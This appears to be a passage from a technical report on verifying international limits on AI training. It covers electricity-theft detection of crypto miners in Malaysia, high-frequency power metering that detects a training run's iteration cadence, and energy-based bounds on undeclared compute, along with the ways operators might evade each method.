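Malaysia has had far more success at finding miners, mainly because so many of them steal their power. The national utility, Tenaga Nasional Berhad (TNB), lost RM4.57 billion (more than $1 billion) to miners at 13,827 premises between 2020 and August 2025. *RM4.57 bil in power stolen for crypto mining since 2020, Parliament told* (Eng, 2025) takes these figures from the energy ministry's reply to a member of parliament. At an assumed price of RM0.50 per kWh, the loss comes to about 9 TWh, an average of roughly 180 MW over the period. This load is only a little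 larger than the one in the running example, but it was spread over nearly 14,000 premises.

Malaysian police and other authorities seized 75,578 mining machines in 3,049 raids between 2022 and May 2026, an average of about 25 a raid, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026). The Straits Times' *3 arrested in Johor for stealing electricity to mine cryptocurrency* (2026) describes a typical recent case, in which police found 71 machines at four premises. At about 3 kW a machine, each of those premises would have drawn a little over 50 kW on average, about half the level at which Koopmanschap and Barten say a site's power use looks like that of any other small business.

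TNB can find such small loads by looking for unbilled electricity, without having to recognize the loads as computing. Miners commonly run a cable around the meter, so the electricity they use doesn't appear on anyone's bill. TNB has been testing meters on distribution transformers, which supply small groups of customers. Suppose one of these meters records 300 kW while the customers' own meters add up to 240 kW. If the wires lose 5 kW, the other 55 kW is going to somebody who isn't paying. The same comparison between supply and sales could miss more than a gigawatt across the United States, but ordinary losses at one transformer are small enough for 55 kW to stand out.

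TNB also uses smart meters, which report consumption in real time. Free Malaysia Today's *TNB lost RM4.57bil to illegal bitcoin mining since 2020* (2025) reports that these meters are meant to reveal tampering, and that TNB keeps a database of the owners and tenants of suspected premises. It is unclear how much of the success is due to metering. The transformer meters were still a pilot in November 2025, so TNB probably found most of the 13,827 premises in other ways, such as inspections and joint operations with other authorities.

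### How far the comparison holds

The Malaysian method works only when electricity is stolen, so it would miss any covert developer who pays the bill. Utility records don't give a reliable total even for cryptocurrency miners in the United States, who pay for their electricity, mostly operate legally and have little reason to hide. EPRI cites a government estimate that cryptocurrency used around 50 TWh in the country in 2024, about 160 times the energy of the running example, but calls the figure uncertain because nobody has to report it.

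Even a successful search would prove less in a data center than in a suspected Bitcoin mine. Most Bitcoin machines can only mine, so police who find 18 of them in a locked shop have proof of mining. Inspectors expect to find accelerators in a declared data center, so their presence wouldn't prove covert training.

Miners also leave traces that a covert training project could avoid. They have to contact a mining pool, which is how investigators in Jiangsu and Zhejiang found them. They also buy specialized machines from a few manufacturers, including Canaan, whose share of revenue from China rose from 2.8% in 2022 to 30.3% in 2024. A training run inside a company's own data center needs no regular contact with outsiders, and it needs no new hardware if it uses machines diverted from other work.

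Covert mining is in one respect harder to find than covert training. Each mining machine works independently and sends out very little data, so a miner can put 20 machines in each of a thousand shops with almost no loss of output. Cambridge lists small, scattered sites and off-grid electricity among the main ways that Chinese miners hid. Splitting a training run that finely would require far more computation, so a large covert run is more likely to be concentrated at a few sites. The failure to find small miners is therefore weak evidence about the chances of finding a new 130 MW training site.

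The biggest difference is that a state breaking a treaty would be doing the hiding itself. In Malaysia, the government, police and utility all wanted to find the miners, and the utility lost money as long as they went undetected. Such a state could instead tell its utility to help conceal the computing. Fuzhou had a small version of this problem, because the city government deceived the national one. But Beijing could investigate the officials, arrest them and make one of them confess on television, and no foreign verifier would have those powers over a state.

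## Can a facility meter tell training from inference?

When an operator moves chips from inference to covert training, the site's average power may hardly change, but its power may start to rise and fall in a regular rhythm. An hourly grid record or a monthly bill averages this rhythm away, while a meter that takes several readings a second can record it. A verifier could therefore use the rhythm to detect diverted load, but so far the evidence for this comes from simulations.

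### The iteration cadence

A large training run repeats the same short cycle many thousands of times. All the accelerators compute at once, each using its own small portion of the training data to work out how the model's parameters should change. They must then exchange results and combine them into one adjustment. Much of their arithmetic hardware waits during the exchange, so their power draw drops. After the adjustment, they all start on the next portion of data, and the power rises again.

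Engineers call one pass through this cycle an iteration, and the regular rise and fall in power is the iteration cadence. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models this cadence from published measurements. In the model, a run completes 0.5 to 1.5 iterations per second, or hertz (Hz). Computing takes up 55% to 80% of each iteration, and power falls by about 30% during the exchange. In the running example, computers use a little over 100 MW of the 130 MW, so the site's load would drop by roughly 30 MW and recover about once a second.

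The swing is this large because the chips' power draw rises and falls together. If N chips fluctuate independently, their ups and downs mostly cancel, and the total fluctuation grows only with √N. If they fluctuate in step, it grows with N, which makes the swing about 316 times larger for 100,000 chips. Kimpson and colleagues measured a single A100, an older NVIDIA accelerator, training alone and found that the rhythm changed its 370 W draw by only a few watts, because it had no other chips to wait for.

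The equipment between the chips and the grid does not normally hide a cycle as slow as a training iteration. Cheerla and Yogarathnam (2026), in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, say that because of server power supplies, a facility's load takes at least roughly 50 milliseconds to change, which is about a twentieth of the length of a typical iteration.

During inference, each server's power also fluctuates, but usually no common cycle synchronizes thousands of servers across a site. Requests arrive at different times and need answers of different lengths, and the software adds new requests and removes finished ones at every step.

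Published descriptions of the training cycle differ. *EasyRider* (2026) says that large clusters may shed 80% to 95% of their load in a fraction of a second, and that this happens every few seconds. In *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026), Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues instead describe power as rising during the data exchange, which they say typically lasts 10 to 30 seconds. Both accounts describe synchronized swings, but a detector designed for swings about one second apart could miss much slower ones.

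### Power swings on real grids

Utilities are already dealing with these swings, for reasons unrelated to treaties. In May 2026, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid-reliability standards, issued the alert *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains that NERC had observed "significant oscillations that occur in seconds", leaving little or no time to respond. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, the alert names AI training and electric arc furnaces as the loads most likely to force oscillations on the grid.

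The most detailed public record of one site comes from the Virginia utility Dominion Energy. In July 2025, power on a 230-kilovolt line began swinging by 10 to 15 MW after a nearby line went out of service, and the grid looked like it was becoming unstable. In *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026) traced the swings to a data center rated at 100 MW, whose load had been rising and falling 0.4 times a second since before the outage.

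The engineers then reviewed about a year of records, starting when the site first drew power in June 2024. The site's swings had a frequency of 0.7 Hz during the first summer and 0.2 Hz for most of the time after that. The 0.4 Hz swings appeared only after nearly a year. Each pattern lasted at least several days. Mishra and colleagues do not say what the data center was computing, so the swings may not have come from AI training.

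The Dominion record also shows how quickly a swing spreads out. One line was out of service, so a single line supplied the whole area and carried nearly all the swing. At the next substation, the swing divided among two transformers and several other lines. The nearest power plant, with a capacity of 700 MW, showed no relevant response. A meter on the site's own supply would therefore record the swing clearly, while one further upstream might pick up only a small part of it.

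Several very large sites together could affect a much wider area. Ko and Zhu simulated seven 1 GW data centers on a simplified model of the western North American grid, with the data centers making up 11.5% of demand. Swings in the data centers' power draw made the grid's frequency vary by up to about 0.2 Hz, and generators in different zones swung in opposite directions. But the model grid already had unstable oscillations near 1 Hz, which amplified the swings, so the simulation probably exaggerates how far away a real training run would be noticeable.

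A verifier might also compare sites to find a run split between them. Chaudhary and colleagues simulated three data centers whose utilities recorded power once a second. They looked for swings that happened at all three together, using an index that, when the sites vary by similar amounts, equals

SI = (1 + (N − 1) × ρ) ÷ N

Here N is the number of sites and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. Three uncorrelated sites score 0.33, and three with a correlation of 0.8 score 0.87. The method depends on frequent exchanges between the sites, so the index would have less signal to detect if each site trained alone for long stretches.

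### A simulated facility

Kimpson and colleagues designed a detector for a single facility meter and tested it on simulated power records. The main workload takes 90% of the facility's peak AI power. A compliant operator uses that share for inference, and a violator uses it for a covert training run. In both cases, four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs use the remaining 10%, so even the compliant facility's power draw has some weak rhythms.

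The simulation uses Ko and Zhu's model of training but adds drift to the cadence. In a real run, the cadence drifts because every chip has to wait for the slowest, so an overheating chip or a congested network link can slow the whole run for tens of seconds to hours. The researchers varied the amount of simulated drift from one test to the next.

The researchers had to build their own inference model because Ko and Zhu had left inference out, assuming that it runs on separate equipment that uses less power. The researchers deliberately made inference power noisy, with strong fluctuations at many different speeds. In the range of frequencies they searched, these fluctuations add up to more than the training rhythm, but they are spread out instead of concentrated at one frequency.

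### Following a rhythm that drifts

The detector works on five minutes of meter readings at a time. It divides them into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each, and measures how strongly the power fluctuates at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz in every frame. It then compares each frequency with the others in the same frame:

L = ln(S ÷ S_median)

S is the strength of the fluctuation at one frequency, and S_median is the median strength across all 23 frequencies. L is 0 at a frequency with the median strength and 2 at a frequency with 7.4 times the median strength.

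During training, one frequency should stand out in frame after frame, though it may move gradually up or down. The detector considers every possible path through the frames, choosing one frequency in each, and keeps the path with the highest score:

V = (1/n) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ × Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

Here n is the number of frames, and kⱼ is the number of the path's frequency in frame j, counting up from the lowest. The first sum is higher when the path passes through strong frequencies. The second applies a penalty, scaled by λ = 1, for every step from one frequency to the next. Random noise also produces strong frequencies, but they jump around from frame to frame, so the penalty cancels much of what a path gains by following them.

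Suppose the training rhythm is 7.4 times stronger than the median in all 36 frames and drifts by ten steps in total. Its score is (36 × ln 7.4 − 10) ÷ 36, or about 1.7. In one of the paper's examples, inference scored 0.73. The alarm threshold is about 0.91, because only 1% of simulated records from compliant facilities score higher. The method comes from sonar and searches for gravitational waves, which also involve following a faint tone as its pitch changes.

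The detector caught every simulated run when the cadence was steady or drifted moderately, and 96% of runs at the largest drift tested. A simpler test, which looks for a peak at one fixed frequency, caught 98% of runs with a steady cadence but only 23% once the cadence drifted by 0.4 Hz. The detector always came within four percentage points of a near-ideal test, which caught every run but had to know the average pattern of both kinds of facility in advance. No real verifier would have that information.

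### How fast the meter has to be

The meter needs to take at least two readings a second, and each reading should average the power over no more than half a second. Averaging for longer removes the rhythm. If a meter averages over τ seconds, the fraction of a swing at frequency f that remains in its readings is

|sin(πfτ) ÷ (πfτ)|

Averaging over half a second leaves 64% of a 1 Hz swing, while averaging over one second removes it completely, because every reading then covers exactly one high phase and one low phase.

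| Meter | Share of a 1 Hz swing left after averaging | Unconcealed runs caught in five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 readings a second, no averaging | 100% | nearly all |
| 20 readings a second, half-second averages | 64% | 94% |
| 20 readings a second, one-second averages | 0% | 32% |
| 1 reading a second, no averaging | 100%, but too few readings to follow it | 33% |
| 1 reading every two seconds | the same | no better than chance |
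| 15-minute averages, as in many utility records | almost none | none |

The last row is calculated from the formula, not simulated. A 15-minute average covers about 900 iterations and would reduce a 30 MW swing to at most 1/2,800 of its size, or about 10 kW. Billing-meter error at a 400 MW site is nearly 200 times larger. Even a perfect meter read once every 15 minutes could not reveal a one-second rhythm, however many months of data the verifier collected.

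Two readings a second is a bare minimum, and a faster meter would be safer because a slow one can show a fast swing at the wrong frequency. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at a cryptocurrency mine in Texas. An instrument reporting 30 times a second showed a swing of 25 MW at about 7.5 Hz, but a faster recorder at the same site showed that the swing was actually 50 MW at about 23 Hz. The simulated meter also shows training cadences above 1 Hz at the wrong frequency when it takes only two readings a second, though the tracker still finds them. A real meter with a sharp filter to prevent such errors would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole search range.

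Some grid equipment is already fast enough. Utilities' ordinary control systems collect readings only every one to five seconds, but Chatterjee and colleagues say phasor measurement units, which many utilities use to watch for oscillations, report 30 to 120 times a second. These units also track swings between 0.1 and 2 Hz well, the whole range the tracker searches. Dominion found its data center's changing rhythms in records from instruments of this kind.

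More large computing sites may soon have power recorders. In its alert, NERC asks utilities to install them, with continuous recording at a lower resolution and short bursts at a higher one. It also asks grid planners to collect information on each site's use, including the percentages of AI training and inference. A utility that did both would have a site's declared use and a record of its power, but the alert doesn't require either step. E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid* reports that NERC plans binding standards, which could take effect in 2027 if federal regulators approve them.

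### Operators who try to hide

Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways of disguising a run, at 46 settings in all. The tracker still detected at least 95% of five-minute windows at 43 of those settings. Two of the disguises hid the run better than the rest.

| | Most effective disguise | Second most effective |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute windows that escaped | 73% | 55% |
| Extra computation needed | 93% | 267% |
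| Runs caught within an hour | 44% | 68% |
| Runs caught within six hours | 75% | 100% |
| Runs caught within a day | 87% | 100% |

A covert run lasts much longer than five minutes, so the verifier gets many chances to catch it, with 288 five-minute windows in a day. But if each window had a 1% false-alarm rate, a compliant facility would set off about three false alarms a day, so the verifier needs a way to combine the windows into one decision.

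The researchers first convert each window's score into a p-value, which is the probability that a compliant facility would score at least as high. They then calculate

e = 1 ÷ (2√p)

and multiply the results from successive windows. A window with a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, and an unremarkable window with a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.7. The alarm sounds when the total passes 1,000. Five windows in a row with a p-value of 0.01 would be enough. If the windows are independent, the chance of ever falsely accusing a compliant facility stays below 0.1%, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated days at compliant facilities, the test raised three false alarms, which is consistent with that limit.

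Against the most effective disguise, the test missed 13% of runs after a day. The same test would probably never catch most of these, however long it ran, because in 25 of the 200 simulated runs the evidence did not build up over time. A more sophisticated version of the tracker raised detection of this disguise from 28% to 36% of windows, which suggests that better software alone would recover only part of the loss.

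The extra computation is a substantial deterrent if the estimates hold. On the same chips, 93% more computation would lengthen the running example from 100 days to 193 and raise its energy use from 0.31 TWh to about 0.6 TWh, while 267% more would lengthen it to about a year. But the researchers measured these increases by training a model with 30 million parameters on a single accelerator, and frontier models are thousands of times larger. When they adjusted the training settings to suit the most effective disguise, the extra computation it required fell from 93% to 81%. A state with a large research staff might reduce it further, or find a disguise that nobody has tested.

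### A small run on a large campus

All of these detection rates come from synthetic data. Ko and Zhu report that the training model's output resembles published power records, and that researchers at Amazon and Meta found it consistent with their experience. But nobody has checked the inference model against measurements, and both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate depend on it. Other work on data-center power has a similar weakness. Cheerla and Yogarathnam reviewed 160 documents on how data centers respond to grid disturbances, and found no model of a specific facility that had passed a test against a measured event it wasn't fitted to.

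A real covert run would probably use a smaller share of the facility's AI power than the 90% used in most of the tests. For example, a run that took 60,000 chips from a 600,000-chip campus would use about 10%. Kimpson and colleagues also tested smaller shares, down to 20%, and the tracker detected every run. But in those tests, other training and fine-tuning filled the rest of the facility. On a commercial campus, the rest would mostly be inference. They did not test a run that made up only a few percent of the load.

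A rough calculation suggests what such a test would depend on. If the covert run has a share s of the load and inference has the rest, the strength of the rhythm relative to the noise is proportional to

M × (s ÷ (1 − s))²

where M is the number of equal groups of inference servers that fluctuate independently of one another. Reducing the run from half of the load to a tenth makes its rhythm 81 times fainter. Reducing it to 2% makes it 2,400 times fainter. But a large campus might have thousands of independent groups, which could make up for most or all of that loss. Whether a small diversion is visible therefore depends on how independently inference servers fluctuate from second to second, and there are no published measurements of this from a large commercial site.

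The verifier could also place meters closer to the chips. The 150 MW Meta site that Ardestani and colleagues describe has five buildings with four halls each, or about 4,000 accelerators per hall. A covert run on 12,000 chips would be 2% of a 600,000-chip campus, but it could fill three halls of that size. Metering each hall would then come much closer to the conditions in the simulation. The advantage would shrink if the operator spread the run over many halls.

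These would have to be new meters, since Meta's power monitoring takes a reading only every one to three seconds, which Ardestani and colleagues found too slow to follow the swings.

### Other loads with a rhythm

An alarm shows that a facility's power has a persistent rhythm, which does not prove secret training. The most important innocent explanation is permitted training. Many data centers do both training and inference, and an agreement might permit fine-tuning or training runs below a certain size, which the tracker would also detect. Kimpson and colleagues say that identifying the run behind a rhythm and its size would also require energy totals, which give only a weak limit on how much computing a dishonest operator has done.

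A facility meter is no better than electricity totals at revealing covert training that replaces similar declared training, because the rhythm in power draw is present before and after the switch. The meter is most useful at a site that has declared only inference, where any strong, lasting rhythm would call for an explanation.

A regular power cycle at an inference site might have an innocent cause. Some operators set aside a pool of servers to process incoming prompts, or run large batches of requests overnight, and either can produce such a cycle. The researchers tested three detection programs on five kinds of simulated non-training load, including a power controller that repeatedly switched up and down and an inference service whose requests arrived in regular waves. All three programs classified at least 97% of these records as training. A faster meter would not have helped, because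 the power did follow a training-like pattern.

Hardware can also produce a rhythm by itself. Power management in the A100 that the researchers measured produced one between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz whenever the workload varied. Across thousands of chips these rhythms should mostly cancel, since nothing synchronizes them. The Dominion data center is more worrying, because its 0.4 Hz and 0.7 Hz swings were strong enough to measure on a transmission line and fall within the range that the tracker searches. If that site had declared only inference, a verifier would probably have raised an alarm, possibly a false one.

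The site's most common rhythm, 0.2 Hz, is below the range. Training at that frequency might go undetected, although a swing that isn't perfectly smooth also produces weaker fluctuations at multiples of its frequency, such as 0.4 and 0.6 Hz. The verifier could also search lower frequencies by using frames longer than 16 seconds.

Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of known harmless rhythms for each facility, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments. To make the list, someone would need access to the facility's hardware, and the verifier could then miss a real training run at any frequency on the list.

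### When the grid requires smoother power

Utilities want data centers to reduce the swings that the detector relies on. Chatterjee and colleagues list limits that include 25 MW for repeated changes on the American Transmission Company's network and 10 MW within any five seconds in Texas. The running example's 30 MW swing would exceed both. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that Southern Company, another American utility, limits swings between 0.1 and 5 Hz to 10 MW. Operators can comply by installing batteries or other equipment that smooths the swings before they reach the grid connection.

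Partial smoothing might leave enough of the rhythm to detect. When the simulated delivery equipment removed half of the swing near the cadence, the tracker's detection rate fell by no more than two percentage points. When it removed 90% or more near the middle of the search range, the rate fell to between 45% and 63%. Reducing a 30 MW swing to 10 MW removes about two thirds of it, which lies between the two cases. The power draw of a covert run on fewer than about 33,000 H100s would swing by less than 10 MW, so the Texas limit would not require the operator to smooth it.

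Complete smoothing would defeat a meter at the grid connection. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate this case, but they propose moving the meter, or adding a second one, between the smoothing equipment and the accelerators. A meter on a battery's own connection would work too, because the battery has to charge and discharge in time with the training. The verifier could also ask why a site that only does inference needs smoothing equipment, though the operator may have installed it to satisfy a utility that applies the same rules to every large customer.

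Moving the meter gets harder as the smoothing moves closer to the chips. *EasyRider* places its equipment at individual racks, so a verifier would need to put meters inside the data hall, between that equipment and the servers. Meta evens out the load with software that runs on the accelerators themselves. Ardestani and colleagues report that the software completely removed the training pulses from the power draw of a very large cluster and slowed the work by less than 3%. The tracker might still detect a faint rhythm in power that looks smooth on a graph, but nobody has published a test. If it can't, moving the meter won't help, because the power is already smooth when it enters the chip. The verifier would then have to look for other traces of training, perhaps with sensors on the chips.

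## Can a facility's energy use show how much computing was done?

Smoothing a site's power draw removes the fluctuations caused by training, but every operation a chip performs still uses some electricity. A verifier could therefore check the site's total energy use. The operator would declare how many operations its chips performed, and the verifier would calculate how much energy they should have used. If the meter showed much more, that would suggest undeclared work.

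This comparison doesn't require a record from before a covert run began. In principle, it could even reveal secret training that replaces similar declared training, because the facility would use the same energy but the operator would have less declared work to account for it.

Energy use is hard to convert into a number of operations. Baker and colleagues say there is no simple way to deduce a chip's rate of computation from outside measurements. Scher and Thiergart question how closely power use tracks a chip's workload, especially if the operator is trying to mislead the verifier.

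### The energy of one operation

Engineers measure the energy of a single operation in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule. The researchers who designed the rhythm detector took up this question in a second paper, which they released in October 2026 and revised in November. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write the energy per operation as

r ≈ κ × α × C × V²

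Here κ depends on the number format, α on the data, and C mainly on how far the data has to travel, while V is the chip's supply voltage. The effects of κ, α and C were measured on an A100 multiplying large matrices, and the effect of V was taken from general knowledge of chips.

| What varies | Highest energy per operation ÷ lowest |
|---|---|
| Number format, from 32-bit to 8-bit | 13.5 |
| Data | 1.88 |
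| Where the chip keeps the data | 1.04 |
| Voltage | about 1.5 (assumed) |

The most energy-intensive combination measured used 19.5 pJ per operation and the least intensive used 0.79 pJ, a 25-fold difference on the same chip. A facility meter records none of these four things.

Number format matters most because multiplying short numbers takes less circuitry than multiplying long ones. The data also matters because transistors use energy when they switch, and fewer switch when each number resembles the last. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) reports that the same calculation on an A100 drew up to 67% more power when the numbers were different. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a later study, which included H100s, that found changes of nearly 40%.

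The effect of data storage was small only because this test reused each number many times. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) assumes that an H100 uses 0.52 pJ for a 16-bit operation and 11.68 pJ for each bit it fetches from memory. Fetching one 16-bit number would then use about 187 pJ, as much energy as 360 operations. A chip that answers only a few requests at a time reuses each number much less, so its energy per operation can be far higher.

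Voltage rises with a chip's clock speed, and the operator can lower both by limiting the chip's power. Richart, Paolini and colleagues (2026), in *Green500*, ran the same benchmark twice on a Swiss cluster of 320 H100s. It used 32.3 kWh with a limit of 700 W per chip and 25.6 kWh with a limit of 450 W, although the second run took 12% longer. A verifier who assumed the 700 W setting would allow for 6.7 kWh more than the slower run used, which is enough to repeat a quarter of the benchmark at 450 W.

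### Deriving the hidden-compute bound

The hidden-compute bound, β, is the largest amount of undeclared computation that an energy reading cannot rule out. Kimpson and colleagues express it as a share of the machine's capacity at full speed in the declared number format. If β is 0.5, the undeclared work could be as much as half that capacity.

They assume that the meter is perfect, that the operator can't tamper with it, and that the declared work ran. A power meter can't confirm that last assumption, so the verifier would have to check it another way.

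Suppose the operator declares D operations. The most energy that honest work could plausibly have used is

r_high × D + E_high

where r_high is the highest plausible energy per declared operation and E_high is the highest plausible energy for everything else, such as idling and cooling. To avoid accusing an honest operator, the verifier has to accept any reading up to this total. But the declared work may have used only r_low per operation, and everything else only E_low. The difference could have powered undeclared work. If each undeclared operation uses at least r_hidden, the number of them cannot exceed

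[(r_high − r_low) × D + (E_high − E_low)] ÷ r_hidden

Undeclared work also needs time on the chip. If the declared work takes up a fraction h of the machine's capacity, at most 1 − h of the time is left. The undeclared work might use a number format that runs γ times as fast as the declared one, so it could equal the work of at most (1 − h) × γ machines.

Both limits apply, so the bound is the smaller of the two:

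β(h) = min { h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden + ΔE ÷ (r_hidden × C_max), (1 − h) × γ }

Here ΔE is E_high − E_low, and C_max is the number of operations the machine could perform if it ran at full speed in the declared format for the whole period.

### Measurements on an A100

Kimpson and colleagues assume the verifier can confirm that the declared work used 16-bit numbers. That narrows the range of energy per operation for declared work from 25-fold to twofold (1.10 to 2.19 pJ). The idle chip's power draw ranged from 62.9 W when cold to 96.2 W just after heavy use. Allowing for 5% meter error at each end widens this range to 41.2 W.

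To find the least energy that undeclared work could use, the researchers ran a fixed declared workload in a ten-second window, added varying amounts of 8-bit work, and measured how much the energy use rose. The data were all zeros, which take the least energy to process. Each added operation used about 0.53 pJ, and the researchers used the lower confidence limit of 0.51 pJ. An A100 can perform 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so γ is 2 and β can exceed 1.

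With these values, the energy limit is about 2.14h + 0.26 and the time limit is 2 − 2h.

| Declared share of capacity, h | Energy limit | Time limit | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 0.20 | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.42 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.70 | 1.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1.00 | 2.39 | 0 | 0 |

A machine with no declared work has plenty of time for hidden training, but the verifier can predict its energy use fairly well. The energy use of a fully occupied machine is much less certain, but the machine has no time for anything else. The worst case lies between these two, where the limits that time and energy place on hidden training are equal. Since the operator decides how much work to declare, the verifier has to assume the worst case, which is 1.16 machines.

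The figure of 1.16 probably overstates what could go unnoticed, because it assumes the most favorable value for every quantity. It also uses the manufacturer's top speeds. With the speeds the researchers reached, it falls to 0.91.

They therefore tested how much undeclared work an energy check would miss in practice. They ran pairs of workloads with the same declared operations on another A100. One run in each pair was honest and used data that takes a lot of energy to process, while the other used data that takes less energy and also did undeclared 8-bit work. The check accepted any energy total less than three standard deviations above the average of the honest runs. It passed runs with up to 0.41 machines' worth of undeclared work, at a declared use of about 22%. The formula allows up to 0.72 at that declared use.

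For a verifier with only a meter and a checked number format, the true limit is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16 machines. But the undeclared operations in the test took only 0.54 pJ each, close to the energy needed to multiply zeros, which produces nothing useful. Kimpson and colleagues also measured realistic AI work, which took at least 2.53 pJ per operation. At that rate, the same spare energy would have covered about 0.09 machines, so the test is weaker evidence about useful computing than the 0.41 figure suggests.

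### How further checks lower the bound

A verifier can reduce β by learning more about the declared work or by making assumptions about the undeclared work. Kimpson and colleagues add this information and these assumptions one at a time.

| What the verifier knows or assumes, cumulatively | β | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Energy and the declared number format | 1.16 | Other evidence shows that the declared work ran |
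| The chip's clock speed and use of memory | not calculated | Nobody can yet deploy a way to observe the clock |
| Energy of the declared work, from re-running it | 0.34 | The verifier's chips closely match the operator's |
| Undeclared work resembles two measured examples | 0.071 | The assumption about the operator's aims is right |
| A narrower range of idle power | 0.059 | The chip stays in use throughout |

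Baker and colleagues describe how a verifier could confirm that a declared training run took place by repeating random stretches of it on a computer that both sides trust and checking that the results match. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents a similar system for companies that pay someone else to fine-tune or run a model. The provider records intermediate results as it works and sends the customer digital fingerprints of them. The customer can then choose any part of the work for a secure processor to repeat. An energy check would also measure the electricity that the repeated work used, so the verifier would no longer have to guess how much electricity processing the data took.

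The measurement is useful only if it applies to the operator's chips. When Kimpson and colleagues repeated their tests on three more A100s, the results agreed to within 2–3%. They assumed a gap of 0.05 pJ per operation, which gives a β of 0.34. If the verifier used another manufacturer's chips and the gap were 0.2 pJ, β would be about 0.54.

Chips of the same model may vary more in a large data center than these four did. *PRISM* (2025) tested more than 20,000 NVIDIA chips in production clusters and found that the time they took for the same calculation varied by 1.6% to 14%. Differences in clock speed were a significant cause. Richart and colleagues found that some of their H100 servers slowed down after two or three runs, and the manufacturer traced the problem to defective thermal pads. These differences are in speed, but a chip's energy per operation usually changes with its clock speed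 too.

The verifier also has to know the clock speed at which the operator ran the original work. Otherwise, it might measure the energy at one speed when the operator had used another, and Kimpson and colleagues estimate that β would stay at about 1. Re-running the work would then achieve almost nothing. They suggest three ways to establish the clock speed:

- the chip could report its own speed in a form the operator can't falsify
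- the facility could agree to keep its chips at a fixed speed
- an antenna beside the rack could pick up the clock's radio emissions

None of these is ready to deploy, so the 0.34 and the two lower figures describe a verifier that does not exist yet.

Methods for confirming the declaration are also unfinished. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator could exaggerate its declared work, for example by declaring the same job twice or submitting code with operations that it never ran. They consider the unused operations the hardest of these to detect. Any exaggeration would add to the undeclared work that β allows, because the formula assumes the declaration is true.

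The reduction from 0.34 to 0.071 comes from an assumption about the operator, not a check. A hidden run that only multiplied zeros would be harmless, so Kimpson and colleagues measured something closer to real AI work. They took a layer from Pythia-6.9B, a small published language model, converted it mostly to 8-bit numbers, and ran ordinary text through it. Each extra operation took 2.54 pJ in one version and 3.21 pJ in another. Their lower limit of 2.53 pJ is about five times the energy needed to multiply zeros, so the same spare energy allows about a fifth as many operations.

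The researchers think a serious covert developer would train with 16-bit numbers, because 8-bit training would not produce a capable enough model. If the verifier assumes only that hidden work is 16-bit, β is 0.66 at the first stage and 0.23 after re-running the declared work. Without re-running anything, putting 2.53 pJ into the formula gives a β of about 0.40 when the declared work is known only to be 16-bit. That may be the more relevant figure while nobody can observe the clock. Both versions of the test ran a finished layer rather than training one, and the researchers did not measure the energy of an actual training run, which would be a better basis for the lower figures.

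The researchers made the last reduction in β, to 0.059, by leaving out idle-power readings from a cold chip, since a chip that is busy throughout the period can't also be cold. Uncertainty about idle power still accounts for about 70% of what remains. If a trusted instrument at the site measured idle power directly, β would fall to 0.030.

### An illustration with 100,000 chips

Kimpson and colleagues tested single chips and give no figure for a whole facility. They say that how to calculate one is an open question, because the operator can choose how to divide declared work among chips and number formats. Multiplying 0.059 by 100,000 chips is therefore an extrapolation that they do not make, and applying an A100 result to H100s is a further extrapolation. The result still gives a rough indication of scale.

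At a site with 100,000 H100s, 5.9% of capacity equals 5,900 chips running at top speed. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) calculates that speed as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second for each chip. Over 100 days, those chips could do about 5 × 10²⁵ operations of undeclared work that the verifier could not rule out.

Whether that is good enough depends on the agreement. The site could exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in two days while staying within the bound. At a β of 0.40, exceeding the limit would take about seven hours. But under an agreement with a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, a β of 0.059 would be very useful, because a forbidden run that stayed within it would take more than five years at this site.

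The bound also matters when an operator diverts some chips to covert training. Suppose the operator of the 600,000-chip campus in the earlier example diverts a tenth of them. Baker and colleagues say that training commonly reaches about half of a chip's theoretical speed, so the covert run would do work equal to about 0.05 of the campus's capacity. That is slightly below the bound of 0.059, so even a verifier with every check in the table could not be sure of noticing it.

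A facility meter would probably be less accurate than these figures suggest, because Kimpson and colleagues took their readings from a counter inside the chip. Baker and colleagues expect the error to grow as the meter moves away from the chip, because the verifier has to subtract the energy used by cooling and other equipment. On the Swiss cluster, the power units in the racks showed an average of 274 kW during the benchmark in 2024, while separate meters on the supply rails showed 292 kW in 2025 with the same power limit. Richart and colleagues attribute the difference partly to additional equipment on the rails, such as fans, and partly to how the two sets of instruments sample and combine their readings.

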